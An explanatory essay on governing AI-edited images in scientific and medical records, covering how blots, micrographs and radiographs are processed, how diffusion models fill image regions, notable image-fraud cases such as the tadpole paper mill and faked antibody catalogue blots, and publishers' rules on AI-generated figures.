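# Governing AI-edited images in medical and scientific records

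## Images as evidence, and what generative editing does to them

Research papers and patient records use images as evidence. A biologist prints a picture of dark bands to show that a tissue contains a certain protein, and a radiologist reads a grey picture of a chest to decide whether a patient has pneumonia. Neither the paper's readers nor the radiologist see the tissue itself, so they have to trust the picture. Journals began drafting rules for such pictures in the mid-2000s, when the main worry was Photoshop. Generative AI adds a different worry, because a model can now invent all or part of a picture from a written instruction. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which handles misconduct in publicly funded health research, has warned scientists in *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* that fully AI-made images can be indistinguishable from authentic data.

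### From measurement to picture

A western blot is a laboratory test for proteins. Butler, Paul and colleagues (2019) describe a typical run in *Misleading Westerns*. The researchers crush a tissue sample, dissolve its proteins and load several samples side by side into a gel. An electric current pulls the proteins through the gel and separates them by size. The researchers then transfer the proteins to a membrane and soak it in an antibody that sticks to the protein they are looking for. A second antibody, which carries an enzyme, sticks to the first, and a chemical makes the enzyme give off light. A camera records the glow as bands, with one column, or lane, for each sample.

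Each pixel value rises with the number of photons that hit the matching spot on the sensor, until the sensor saturates. Within limits, a stronger band therefore suggests more protein, but Butler and colleagues found that the reading often doesn't rise in proportion to the amount. They searched more than 100 papers on uterine muscle and found only one that had published data checking whether the two were proportional.

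The camera saves an original file, often a TIFF or the maker's own format, and the figure in the paper is several processing steps away from it. For *Sting and p53 DNA repair pathways are compromised in Alzheimer's disease*, for example, the researchers recorded their blots at 16 bits per pixel, which allows 65,536 levels of brightness. They then inverted the picture so that the glowing bands came out dark, converted it to an ordinary colour format and merged it with a separate photograph of the size markers. All of this is normal practice.

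Micrographs, pictures taken through a microscope, go through a similar process. In fluorescence microscopy, the sensor records the light at each wavelength in shades of grey, and the researcher later picks a colour for each wavelength. Schmied, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses*, set out the usual steps: choose a representative image, crop it, perhaps rotate it, and choose the lowest and highest intensities to display before converting to 8 bits, or 256 levels. They ask researchers to do all this on a copy and to measure before they crop or rotate. *Pooled multicolour tagging for visualizing subcellular protein dynamics* shows why the copy matters. The team made 8-bit JPEGs for viewing, which flattened the dimmest 5% and the brightest 0.25% of pixel values, but their measuring software used the 16-bit files.

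A radiograph records how much of an X-ray beam each part of the body lets through. Hospitals store it in DICOM, the standard format for medical scans and their accompanying information. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022) distinguishes an image "for processing", which the machine has corrected only for the quirks of its detector, from an image "for presentation", which is ready for a person to read. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between the two for breast X-rays. The corrected image holds more contrast levels than the eye can use, so the manufacturer's software compresses the range, and it may also sharpen the picture or reduce its noise. Each manufacturer keeps its method private, and settings differ from place to place. Sharpening or blurring can affect the diagnosis by making the edges of a harmless cyst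 and a tumour look more alike.

*Automatic image quality evaluation in digital radiography using for‐processing and for‐presentation images* (Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and colleagues, 2024) measured how this processing affects image quality scores. The team X-rayed a test object on a machine that stores both raw and processed images, changing only the examination setting (chest, pelvis, skull and so on). For any quality measure, the highest score across settings was at most 1.09 times the lowest in the raw images, but up to 3.6 times the lowest in the processed ones. Some manufacturers let users reach the raw images only through a service mode. The labels can also mislead an outsider, because under the DICOM standard a processed image ready for viewing may still be labelled ORIGINAL.

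Nobody reads an unprocessed blot, micrograph or radiograph, so a rule that banned processing would ban all three. A workable rule has to be based on what the processing did and whether the pixels still depend on the measurement.

### Data images and explanatory images

Data images, such as blots, micrographs and radiographs, are presented as records of something observed or measured. Explanatory images are drawings or diagrams that illustrate an idea without recording an observation, such as a sketch of a drug entering a cell. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates suspect papers, said of photographs, "They are proof that the experiment happened."

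Suppose a researcher asks an image model to add a third receptor to a diagram of a cell. The edit may make the diagram a better or worse explanation, and a reader who doubts it can check the text and the literature. If the researcher makes the same request for a micrograph, the result is a false observation, and the reader has nothing to check it against. The software and the instruction are the same in both cases, but a researcher who publishes the micrograph is claiming to have observed the third receptor.

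Explanatory images can be wrong. Jones (2024), in *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research*, a report for the publishers' association STM, mentions AI-made illustrations with nonsense labels and cartoonish drawings that got into journals. Readers caught them quickly because they know roughly what anatomy looks like. Nobody knows in advance what a particular blot should look like, and Jones expects fake data images to be much harder to spot.

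The use of AI is therefore a poor test for fraud. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist, told Times Higher Education that an AI illustration may be entirely legitimate if its author discloses it, while a conventionally edited photograph may seriously mislead.

### Four kinds of change

The most useful thing to ask about an edit is where the new pixel values come from.

**A uniform adjustment** computes each new value from the old value of the same pixel, with one formula for the whole image. The usual brightness and contrast setting works like this:

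new value = 255 × (old value − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Here *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest intensities to display. Anything below *a* becomes 0 and anything above *b* becomes 255. The formula adds no content, and anyone with the original file and the two numbers can repeat it exactly, but the result can still mislead. Suppose a blot, before inversion, has a background of 600, a faint band at 900 and a strong band at 30,000. If the researcher sets *a* to 1,000, the faint band vanishes. If *a* is 600 and *b* is 1,500, the faint band shows clearly, but the strong band is displayed as 255 and the reader can no longer tell how much stronger it is. This is why Schmied and colleagues recommend identical settings for all images being compared in an experiment. They also advise caution with local contrast tools, which adjust each area according to its surroundings, so equal intensities in different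 parts of an image can look different.

**Cutting and pasting** replaces part of an image with real measurements of something else, taken from elsewhere in the same image or from another one. A person might copy a band into an empty lane, or cover an unwanted spot with a patch of background.

**Learned enhancement** means denoising, sharpening, upscaling or reconstructing an image with a trained model to show the same object more clearly. The model computes new pixel values from the measured ones and from patterns it learned from other images. The measured pixels only partly determine the result, and where the signal is weak, the model can add structure that the object never had.

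**Generative editing** also uses a trained model, but here the model produces new pixels that no instrument measured. It generates them from learned patterns, guided by the surrounding picture and often by a written instruction.

The line between learned enhancement and generative editing is unclear in practice. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys editors that follow written instructions, and lists denoising and deblurring as tasks alongside adding, removing and replacing objects. A researcher who asks such an editor to sharpen a micrograph may consider this enhancement, but the software rebuilds the picture by the same method it would use to add a cell.

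### How a model fills a region

Many image generators are diffusion models. As Zang and colleagues describe the training, software takes an image *z*₀, usually in compressed form, and mixes it with random noise ε:

*z*ₜ = √αₜ · *z*₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

As the step number *t* grows, αₜ shrinks and noise makes up more of the mixture. The model learns to predict the noise in this mixture. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, until an image resembling the training images remains.

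Filling a marked region needs one addition. *Diffusion Models for Wireless Transceivers* (2025), a paper on radio receivers that borrows the technique, outlines a well-known version called RePaint. At every step the model produces a slightly cleaner version of the picture. The software then overwrites the area outside the region with the original pixels, after adding the right amount of noise to them. Finally it puts some noise back and repeats the step, which lets the new content blend with the old at the border. *InverFill* (2026) writes the finished picture as

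*I* = *I*ₘ ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *I*_inpaint ⊙ *M*

where *M* is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In words: original pixels outside, generated pixels inside.

Physicists have used the same method to fill in dead areas of a particle detector. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) explains that the method leaves the known region unchanged and fills the gap with a sample from the model. That sample is one of many possible fillings, and different starting noise gives a different one. Any plausible filling will do for a holiday photograph, but a blot is meant to show which plausible result actually occurred, and the model has no information about that. Autoregressive models, the other main family, have the same problem because they build a picture piece by piece, sampling each piece based on the ones before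 it.

Many current image editors take a typed instruction, with no region marked, and don't keep the rest of the picture fixed. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the editors it studies start from random noise and use the old image only as a guide, so the model has to rebuild even the parts that nobody asked it to change. One editor changed the tone of a portrait while adding an object, and moved one elephant while removing another.

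*ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one openly available model changed the parts of an image it was supposed to leave alone, using 1,053 test edits. The match between the old and new images in those parts scored 12.1 decibels, a typical error of about a quarter of the full brightness range. Small shifts in framing can account for part of such an error. At the model's preferred resolution, the score improved to 22.3 decibels on a smaller set, an error of roughly 8% of the range. Pasting the edited area back into the original through a mask kept everything outside the mask bit-for-bit identical. This protects only what the mask leaves out, and when software drew the masks, the edit still altered a face or text that should have stayed fixed on 48% of turns.

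Repeated editing makes unintended changes worse. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes areas that were meant to stay unchanged drifting towards the generator's typical texture, even when each edit looks realistic. These tests used everyday pictures, and the error may be larger or smaller on a blot or a scan. But the mechanism doesn't depend on what the image shows, so a researcher who asks such an editor only to clean up a label could get back a figure with altered bands.

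### Why copied pixels leave a match

Photons reach a sensor at random, so every exposure has its own fine grain. The grain differs between two photographs of the same membrane, and between two bands in one photograph. When two bands match down to the grain, copying is by far the most likely explanation. The commercial tools ImageTwin and Proofig search for such matches by comparing the images in a paper with millions of published ones. Jones reports that the more advanced tools of this kind can find even cropped or rotated copies.

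A model generates a band from fresh noise, so the same pixel values exist nowhere else unless somebody reuses the generated picture. Bik says that both tools have trouble with AI images. Other software looks for statistical traces of the generator itself, but that test is harder and less certain.

When an edit is generated rather than copied, investigators lose both a warning sign and a way to trace the pixels. Matching copied pixels leads investigators to their source and often shows what the band really was. A generated patch has no such source, so only the original file can show what the instrument recorded there. Bik drew a related contrast in Advanced Science News' *Image fraud gets a boost from AI*. When people build a fake out of existing parts, "at least at some point, some experiments happened", whereas a fully generated image needs no experiment.

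### Integrity, authenticity and truth

People often call an image "genuine" without saying whether they mean authenticity, integrity or veracity, which Jones distinguishes. An image has authenticity if it comes from a particular instrument, and integrity if nobody has made undeclared changes to it. Veracity, or truth, would also require honesty and infallibility, a standard Jones considers too high for any quality check.

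An image can have the first two properties and still mislead. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, gives the example of a busy Paris street that Louis Daguerre photographed in 1838. Daguerre's camera took the picture and nobody tampered with it, but the plate needed four or five minutes of light, so the moving crowd and carriages left no trace. The street looks empty except for a man having his boots polished and the person polishing them.

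Laboratories produce the same kind of gap. A researcher can name the wrong antibody, and no check on the file will reveal it. A researcher can also run a test many times and print the best-looking result. One senior scientist told Jones that the blot in a paper is often a very atypical one that took three months to get. *Alterations in the molecular control of mitochondrial turnover in COPD lung* acknowledges that its example bands, each from one patient, do not always represent the group. Conversely, someone might fabricate a blot for a protein that really does increase in the disease, in which case the claim would be true but the image would not be evidence for it.

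Jones's definition of integrity depends on what the author declares, so if an author fills a damaged lane with generated pixels and discloses it, the image meets the definition. The lane still contains no measurement, so a rule for data images must also specify which kinds of change are acceptable. A technical record of edits won't settle that either because, as ORI points out, it can show that someone made an edit but not whether the edit was legitimate or questionable.

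## Cases of manipulated images and what exposed them

Most known cases of image manipulation in biology involve copying, which a patient reader can spot. The usual baseline is *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), for which Bik, Casadevall and Fang checked more than 20,000 papers for copied images.

### One paper in 25

The team took 20,621 research papers containing the words "Western blot" from 40 journals and the years 1995 to 2014. Bik checked the photographs in every paper by eye. In Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026), Bik recalled that this took about a minute per paper, and that so many people called this impossible that the team dropped the number from the article. When a picture looked repeated, Bik adjusted its colours in an ordinary image viewer to check. Both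 co-authors then reviewed each suspect figure independently, and a paper counted only if all three agreed. That left 782 papers, or 3.8%.

Bik and colleagues found duplicated images in 782 papers. In 230 of these, the same picture represented two different experiments. Often it was a loading control, a band of some common protein that shows each lane received the same amount of sample. Loading controls look much alike, so an author can easily insert one twice by mistake. In another 356 papers, two pictures overlapped, but one was shifted, rotated or mirrored. The remaining 196 had lanes, bands or cells copied within an image, or patches that hid part of one. Bik and colleagues thought misconduct was somewhat more likely where someone had moved or altered the copy, because that takes conscious effort, but they could not determine intent.

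The 3.8% figure excludes both joining lanes that weren't neighbours on the original gel and painting over a smudge in an empty part of the background. Some journals would reject both practices, but neither necessarily makes the data wrong. Counting every retouched blot would have produced a higher figure.

The rate of image duplication stayed below 2% until 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and then remained near or above 4%. Editing software had become widely available, and authors had begun to prepare figures themselves instead of using professional photographers. But older figures also had lower resolution, which may have caused Bik to miss some copying, so part of the rise could be an artefact.

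Differences between journals were larger. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspected manuscripts for manipulation before publishing them, had a rate of 0.3%, against 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. Screening probably explains part of this gap. The journals may also differ in the number of pictures per paper, which the team didn't count. The problem also clustered by author. The team took 559 problem papers, checked 2,425 other papers by their first and last authors, and found duplications in 11.1% of them.

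Bik reported most of the 782 papers to the journals in 2015. Bik told Retraction Watch that by 2026 journals had retracted 177 of the papers, corrected 256 and issued expressions of concern for 42. About 40% still had no notice. One retraction came in 2024, nine years after Bik's report.

### The tadpole paper mill

The 2016 survey compared images only within individual papers. Early in 2020, Bik and three pseudonymous volunteers, Smut Clyde, Morty and Tiger, compared them across papers. *The Tadpole Paper Mill* (2020), a post on Bik's blog Science Integrity Digest, describes more than 400 papers from different authors and hospitals whose blots had similar-looking backgrounds. The group attributed all of the papers to one paper mill, a company that writes papers to order and sells the authorship.

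The bands in these papers were smooth, evenly spaced and shaped like dumbbells or tadpoles, whereas ordinary blots have smears, stains and uneven bands. A pseudonymous user of PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, first noticed that the backgrounds matched between panels of one figure and between papers. Separate blots cannot have the same background grain, so at least one blot in each matching pair had to be false.

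The volunteers also used weaker clues. The papers had similar grey bar charts, and most of the titles followed one template. Readers of the post objected that GraphPad Prism, a popular graphing program, produces such charts by default, and that translators who reuse stored sentences could produce such titles. Both objections are fair, though neither explains a repeated background. In the post, layout and titles count as warning signs only in combination with the blots.

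Of the papers, 101 came from Jining No. 1 People's Hospital in Shandong province. Their authors worked in departments as different as paediatrics and vascular surgery, and few appeared on more than one paper. Medical students in China often needed a published paper to qualify as doctors but had no time for research during their training, which created demand for the mill's papers.

All the papers had passed peer review. Bik told one reader that a reviewer handles one paper at a time and can hardly notice a background that also appears in a paper by other researchers. Someone who sees many submissions has a better chance. In 2018 Jana Christopher, an image integrity analyst, had already described 12 manuscripts with the same features that different research groups had submitted to one family of journals. But some backgrounds also recurred within a single paper, and Bik thought reviewers and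 publishers should have caught those.

Science Integrity Digest left open whether the mill pasted its bands from other pictures or drew them by computer. Most of the papers appeared between 2018 and 2020, before image models that follow written instructions became available. So the mill could fill hundreds of papers with fake blots without such a model, but its methods left a repeating pattern.

### The antibody catalogues

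A western blot's reliability depends on the antibody used to detect the protein. Companies sell millions of different antibodies, and most post a blot in the catalogue to show that the product works, which researchers treat as a test result. Ideally, the blot shows one narrow band at the height expected for the target protein.

In May 2026 Sholto David, who hunts for image problems in published research, was looking for reliable data on a cell line that lacks the protein p53. The catalogue of Thermo Fisher Scientific, probably the world's largest laboratory supplier, included a blot in which several bands were identical once he flipped or rotated them. Reese Richardson, a research integrity specialist at Northwestern University, joined the search. Richardson (2026) reported in *How much of Thermo Fisher's antibody data has been manipulated?* that the two had found more than 100 suspect images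 in the catalogue by the end of the month.

Richardson then widened the search to other companies. According to *1.8万张可疑图片引发商业抗体可靠性争议* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s reporting, software adjusted the black and white levels and the contrast of more than 270,000 catalogue images to bring out anomalies, and Richardson checked the results by hand. The background of a blot usually looks blank, but strong contrast reveals its faint noise and makes painted-over spots stand out.

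In August, Richardson's *At least 15 companies are selling antibodies using faked validation data* listed 18,943 images for 17,495 products from 15 vendors. According to 张, about 13,800 of the images reused one of just seven backgrounds, exactly or almost exactly. In thousands of cases, the background stayed the same while the bands moved to the height required for each advertised protein. G-Biosciences had the most flagged images, 6,388, and every one used one of two backgrounds. In other images, somebody had brushed over or cloned part of the background.

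Some pictures were also used by more than one company. Thermo Fisher, MilliporeSigma, Novus and Boster Bio all showed the same blot for their versions of one antibody. Richardson noticed the blot only because its background noise matched that of a blot for a different Thermo Fisher antibody. The companies probably had the same picture because of private labelling, in which one manufacturer makes a product and other companies sell it under their own names. The picture seems to come with the product, so a vendor may be displaying a false blot it had no part in making.

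The table lists each vendor's flagged images and position as of 26 August 2026, which Richardson collected from the vendors' websites and press reports.

| Vendor | Images flagged | Reply or action |
|---|---|---|
| G-Biosciences | 6,388 | No reply to reporters |
| Thermo Fisher | 5,580 | Stands by its data; review under way |
| LSBio | 2,695 | Promises an investigation with its partners |
| Origene | 2,236 | No reply to reporters |
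| ProteoGenix | 362 | No reply; images gone, products apparently still on sale |
| Bioss | 305 | Preserving records; promises corrections and possible refunds |
| Novus / R&D Systems | 263 | Review under way |
| Antibodies.com | 242 | No comment; removed all 242 products |
| HUABIO | 209 | No reply to reporters |
| Abcam | 185 | Review under way; removes images if the original data are missing |
| Abnova | 154 | No reply to reporters |
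| Santa Cruz Biotechnology | 125 | No reply to reporters |
| Boster Bio | 120 | Says it doesn't manipulate its own data and that bought-in antibodies tend to be worse |
| MilliporeSigma | 39 | Review under way; some products come from outside |
| GeneTex | 38 | Review under way; some products come from outside |

These counts can't be used to rank the vendors by honesty, because Richardson did not audit every catalogue in full and left out many suspicious images whose resolution was too low to judge. The flagged images make up about 7% of those screened, but the true figure could be higher for the same reasons.

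The repository also holds two images from a sixteenth company, NeoBiotechnologies, which showed the same gel picture on two product pages. In its *Commercial Antibody Image Review*, the company blames a website migration and denies manipulating anything. That is plausible for one picture that appears twice, but a migration could not move bands up and down on a fixed background.

Thermo Fisher gave the longest response. Its *Antibody Validation Image Transparency* says the company is reviewing the blots on its website, including those from third parties. The company denied having manipulated or fabricated antibody data, but Richardson points out that this denial leaves room to blame a supplier later. It also added a notice to its product pages that blots may have been edited for presentation unless they are labeled "raw-unedited". Richardson had not yet found an image with that label, and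 the company had not promised to publish the results of its review.

LSBio told *Nature* that the flagged entries made up less than 0.04% of its offering, but its website listed 312,144 antibodies and Richardson had flagged images for 2,536 of its products, or about 0.8%. Bioss was the only company to state which edits it considers acceptable. It allows cropping, resizing and documented brightness or contrast changes to the whole image, but no painting, cloning or enhancement of single bands.

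#### Does a false picture mean a bad antibody?

Philip Barker, a neuroscientist at the University of British Columbia, objected that Richardson had not shown whether any of the antibodies work. A company could doctor the picture of a product that works. Richardson replied that researchers take the pictures as proof that an antibody works and badly need such proof, according to *抗体销售商网站虚假图像多达近1.9万张* (李, 2026), a summary of *Science*'s coverage.

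Barker is right that many antibodies fail independent tests, but those tests don't connect the failures to doctored pictures. The best of them use knockout cells, in which scientists have disabled the gene for the target protein, so a good antibody should detect nothing. 张 cites a 2023 study of 614 commercial antibodies in which more than half fell short of the vendors' claims. Virk (2026), in *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples*, also drew on knockout tests of 614 antibodies and counted 97, or 15.8%, that failed in every application tested. To settle Barker's question, someone would have to compare the failure rates of antibodies with altered pictures and those with unaltered ones.

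The objection changes little about the pictures themselves, because a blot with a borrowed background is false evidence even if the antibody is excellent. How the forgery came about remains uncertain. Richardson suspects that painted blots hide inconvenient test results and that, when blots share a background, often nobody ran a test at all. Image specialists whom 张 cites are more cautious. They say somebody may have moved a real band onto a cleaner background, and no one can tell why without the original data.

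The evidence suggests this was conventional editing. Richardson attributes the painting to Photoshop or a similar program, and the repeated backgrounds come from copying. Chemistry World's *Antibody data manipulation extends to thousands of images across 15 suppliers* adds that the investigators traced some of the suspected manipulation back more than a decade. Richardson does suspect AI was used for text elsewhere in Thermo Fisher's catalogue, where product pages attributed quotations to research papers that did not contain them.

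### The rat and the ruler

The first AI image to cause a public scandal in a journal was an explanatory drawing, not data. In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article on sperm stem cells with illustrations from Midjourney, an image generator. One drawing showed a rat with enormous genitals, surrounded by labels that were not words. Readers ridiculed it online, and the journal retracted the article within days. The authors had not invented an observation, and they had openly credited Midjourney, but disclosing the tool did not make the drawing correct.

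A Chinese case from November 2026 is more serious, because the pictures were supposed to show experiments. The *Journal of Translational Medicine* had published a paper the previous December on microplastics and a cancer of the upper throat. The first listed affiliation was a hospital of Central South University in Changsha, Hunan province. Readers noticed that the address gave the province as "Human" and that the postcode ended in a letter instead of a digit. They also noticed that the rulers showing the size of the samples in two figures had 12 divisions per centimetre instead of ten. 熊 and 冯 (2026) reported on 17 November, in *医学实验图片疑似AI生成？*, that reporters from the newspaper 新京报 (*Beijing News*) had checked the published paper and confirmed both the misprints and the rulers. 冯 (2026) reported in *中南大学通报附属医院3篇论文争议* that readers also thought the tumours in the pictured mice looked biologically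 implausible.

The readers suspected that AI had made the pictures, but some of their clues are stronger than others. The misspelt province shows carelessness, which is common in human work too. The rulers are stronger evidence, because a photograph of an ordinary ruler would show ten divisions, while an image model can produce a realistic ruler with the wrong number of lines. However, a person using a drawing program could have made the same error.

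The university announced its findings on 19 November, two days after the first newspaper report. Experts had examined laboratory records, raw data and submission records, and interviewed the people involved. The university's notice, which appears in 新京报's *中南大学通报附属医院AI论文争议* (2026), covers this paper and two others from its hospitals, one in *Cell Death & Disease* and one in *Scientific Reports*. The university concluded that all three contained fabricated or falsified data and figures. It also found improper authorship in the first two and a breach of research ethics rules in the microplastics paper.

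The microplastics paper's first and corresponding authors were each demoted one professional grade and barred from working on publicly funded research for ten years. The *Cell Death & Disease* paper's two lead authors received a five-year funding ban. All four also lost the right to be promoted or to recruit graduate students for five years.

The notice contains no finding that AI made any of the images. The fabrication is established, but the use of AI remains a suspicion, though the newspaper called the matter an AI paper dispute in its headline. This hardly mattered to the university, because its experts could compare the figures with the laboratory's records without working out which software had produced them.

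### Why caught cases cannot give a rate

Estimates of how often papers have image problems vary widely, even for ordinary copying. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a 2025 study of research on one type of brain haemorrhage, found problems in 40% of articles. It compares this with earlier figures of 4% in Bik's sample, 6.1% in one cell biology journal, 16% in a toxicology journal and 19% in animal studies of depression. Some fields and journals may have more problems than others, but the researchers also counted different things.

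The reported rate of image duplication can depend heavily on how duplication is defined. Oksvold examined 120 papers from three cancer journals and reported duplicated images in 24.2%. Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals and reported a rate of 6.8%. Many of Oksvold's duplicates showed the same experiment twice, which Bik's team did not consider improper.

Even with an agreed definition, the share of papers that investigators catch depends on two unknowns:

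share caught = share with a forged image × sensitivity

The formula assumes no false alarms. Bik's team guarded against them by requiring three people to agree, but had no way to measure sensitivity, the fraction of forgeries that the search finds. Bik told Retraction Watch that the screen must have missed many problems. Image-matching software now catches copies that a human reader would miss, so the share caught can rise even if the amount of cheating stays the same.

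Generated images are much harder to detect. Repetition exposed the tadpole blots and most of the antibody pictures, and absurd details exposed the rat and the rulers. A competent forger can avoid both by generating a new background for every blot, and by leaving the ruler out of the photograph or checking its markings before submitting. The rulers were also unusually easy to check, since readers know that a centimetre has ten millimetres.

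Even with the tadpole papers, Bik worried that the group might have spotted only the obvious frauds, The Wire reported. Paper mills have since begun to use AI-made figures as well, according to *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, an article on the American Society for Microbiology's adoption of screening software. The article gives no count.

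The known cases are compatible with very different rates of forgery, depending on what share investigators catch. Suppose investigators find a generated data image in one of every thousand papers they check. The true rate is 0.2% if they catch half of such forgeries and 10% if they catch one in a hundred.

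## Which edits journals allow

Bik and colleagues did not count joined lanes or painted-over smudges as improper, though some journals would have. Many journals decide which edits to allow using a rule that Mike Rossner, then managing editor of the *Journal of Cell Biology*, and the cell biologist Kenneth Yamada explained in their 2004 article *What's in a picture?* The publisher Elsevier repeats the rule almost word for word in its *Artwork and media instructions*, and tells its editors in *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation* that the policy comes from the *Journal of Cell Biology*. Publishers have since added rules about which tools authors may use, and these vary far more between publishers.

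### The rule from 2004

The rule forbids authors to enhance, hide, move, remove or add any individual feature of an image. Authors may change the brightness, contrast or colour balance of a whole image, as long as nothing in the original disappears. If they join pieces from different places, they must show where the joins are. Rossner and Yamada also told authors to keep the data exactly as the instrument recorded it.

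Even treatment protects comparisons. A reader learns from a blot by comparing one band with its neighbours, so a researcher who darkens a single band has changed the result. Rossner and Yamada counted this as misconduct even if the paper's conclusion would survive it. A linear change to the whole image keeps the differences between bands in proportion, provided no value hits the top or bottom of the scale. A gamma change, which raises each brightness value to a power, does not:

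new value = 255 × (old value / 255)^γ

With γ = 0.5, three evenly spaced bands at 64, 128 and 192 move to about 128, 181 and 221, which makes the first gap larger than the second. Such a change can bring out dim detail, and the rule allows it if the author discloses it in the figure legend.

The ban on hiding things also covers the background. A scanned blot always has some grey in it, and raising the contrast until the background turns white may also erase faint bands. Rossner and Yamada also told authors not to clean up a background with Photoshop's cloning tool, because what looks like dirt or contamination to the author may be real, and another scientist might recognise it. They added that readers often take a clean picture as a sign of careful, repeated work, so retouching can mislead them about the quality of an experiment as well as its result.

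Authors need to mark splices because readers assume that neighbouring lanes ran side by side on one gel, and that a micrograph shows one field of view. An author may cut out a whole lane and close the gap, but should leave a thin line at the join. Combining lanes from different gels to compare protein levels is unacceptable even with a line, and Rossner and Yamada told authors to rerun all the samples on one gel. Two gels can differ in exposure time and in how much protein reached the membrane, so a stronger band on one may not indicate more protein in the sample.

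The original file lets others check whether the adjustments lost any information. It also sets the maximum resolution. Rossner and Yamada considered it a misrepresentation to give an image more pixels than the camera recorded, because the software would have to create data the original lacked. They were writing about ordinary resizing, which estimates each extra pixel from its neighbours. Their argument applies more strongly to a model that fills a region from learned patterns.

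According to the Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct*, Rockefeller University Press, which publishes the *Journal of Cell Biology*, distinguishes "inappropriate" manipulation, which breaks the guidelines without affecting how readers interpret the data, from "fraudulent" manipulation. The distinction is useful because most authors who break the rule seem to mean no harm. Rossner once estimated that a fifth of the journal's accepted manuscripts had at least one figure that the authors had to remake, and nearly all of those authors had altered the figure innocently.

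Other journals have adopted much of this. The Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development's *Appropriate Image Processing*, a guide for researchers, compared eight leading journals and journal groups as of January 2025 and found the major guidelines consistent. The details vary, though. The Nature Portfolio journals call touch-up tools unacceptable, while *The EMBO Journal* says authors should avoid them. *The BMJ* asks authors to describe any cleaning or enhancement in the legend, which suggests some cleaning is allowed. *The Lancet* had instructions for image files but none for image processing.

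### What publishers allow AI to do

The table shows whether an author may use generative AI for each kind of image, including graphical abstracts, which are single pictures that summarise a paper. Elsevier's rules are in *Generative AI policies for journals*, which it revised in June 2026. Springer Nature's are in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and the newer *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. For Cell Press, an Elsevier imprint, and the Science journals, the table follows *Cell Reports AI policy* and *Science Advances AI policy*, two summaries from Manusights, a commercial service that tracks journal rules.

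| Publisher | Data images | Charts | Diagrams | Graphical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | No | Yes, if derived from the data by a reproducible method | Yes, with disclosure | Only with dedicated illustration tools |
| Cell Press | No | Yes, if derived from the data and declared | Yes, if declared | Not with general-purpose AI image tools |
| Springer Nature | No, unless the publisher approves | The ban doesn't cover simple graphs | No, with three exceptions; the ban doesn't cover flow charts | No, with the same exceptions |
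| Science journals | Only with the editors' permission | Editing and formatting, if declared | Only with the editors' permission | Only with the editors' permission |

PLOS applies one rule to all AI tools. Authors may use them if they name the tool, explain how they used it and checked its output, and say which parts of the article it affected, according to a 2026 *Nature* careers article reprinted on the website Dementia Researcher. In January 2025, the medical journal *JAMA* discouraged AI-made images of every kind unless the AI was part of the study's design or methods.

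#### Can an Elsevier author alter a genuine image?

Elsevier's August 2026 summary of its new policy, *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), has a puzzling sentence about blots, scans and other primary research images. It bars authors from using AI to create or alter images of experimental data "that were not directly obtained in the research". Read literally, this covers only data that the authors never obtained, so a researcher who had run a real blot could argue that AI may alter the picture.

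The full policy contains the same sentence but rules out this reading. The next sentence extends the ban to adjustments of brightness, contrast and colour balance, which authors should make only with "established image processing software". Authors can only brighten an image that already exists, so the ban must cover genuine images. The questions and answers below the policy omit the confusing clause, and a table there marks primary research images as "Not permitted". An Elsevier author therefore may not alter a genuine blot with AI, although someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude otherwise.

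Elsevier exempts AI that forms part of the research method, such as AI-assisted imaging, if the authors describe it well enough for others to reproduce it. The exemption could cover a trained denoiser used as a documented step in taking the image, but the same model might be forbidden for tidying the figure afterwards.

#### Exceptions that have little to do with evidence

Elsevier's policy lets an author use a chatbot's schematic drawing as Figure 1, but not as the graphical abstract. The drawing would be no more misleading there than in the paper. Elsevier's reason is partly about rights, and it recommends tools such as BioRender because their ready-made icons have clear licences. Authors also need permission from the editor and the publisher before they submit AI-made cover art. Elsevier's book division is stricter than its journals, and *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned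 Content* rules out using AI to create or alter any image.

Copyright also explains much of Springer Nature's position. The company says it can't permit generative images while the legal questions remain broadly unresolved. It makes exceptions for pictures from agencies under contract, for articles specifically about AI, and for tools built on particular scientific data that people can attribute and check. Authors must label all of these inside the image. The third exception could matter for data images, since a laboratory might train a model on its own microscope pictures. Even if the training data is well documented, the model's output can still show a cell that wasn't in the sample.

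In August 2026 Springer Nature also issued a framework, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), that governs AI use by risk level, "not by tool type". Low-risk uses are likely to be reversible and verifiable, while forbidden ones include fabricating results and creating photorealistic images. The company's newer guidance presents this framework on the same page as the general ban on generative images. An AI-drawn diagram of a cell looks harmless under the framework, but the image policy prohibits it.

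A slide by two editors at the Science journals shows that the journals once banned AI-made text and images unless the editors gave explicit permission (Vinson and Kmec, in *AI in Publishing*). They later relaxed the rule for text but kept it for images, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. Under the current policy, as Manusights describes it, authors need permission to use AI to generate, refine or edit purely illustrative figures, but may use it to edit or format "visualizations of research data". That phrase presumably means charts. Someone could read it broadly enough to include micrographs, but the journals have a separate rule against selectively altering any part of a digital image.

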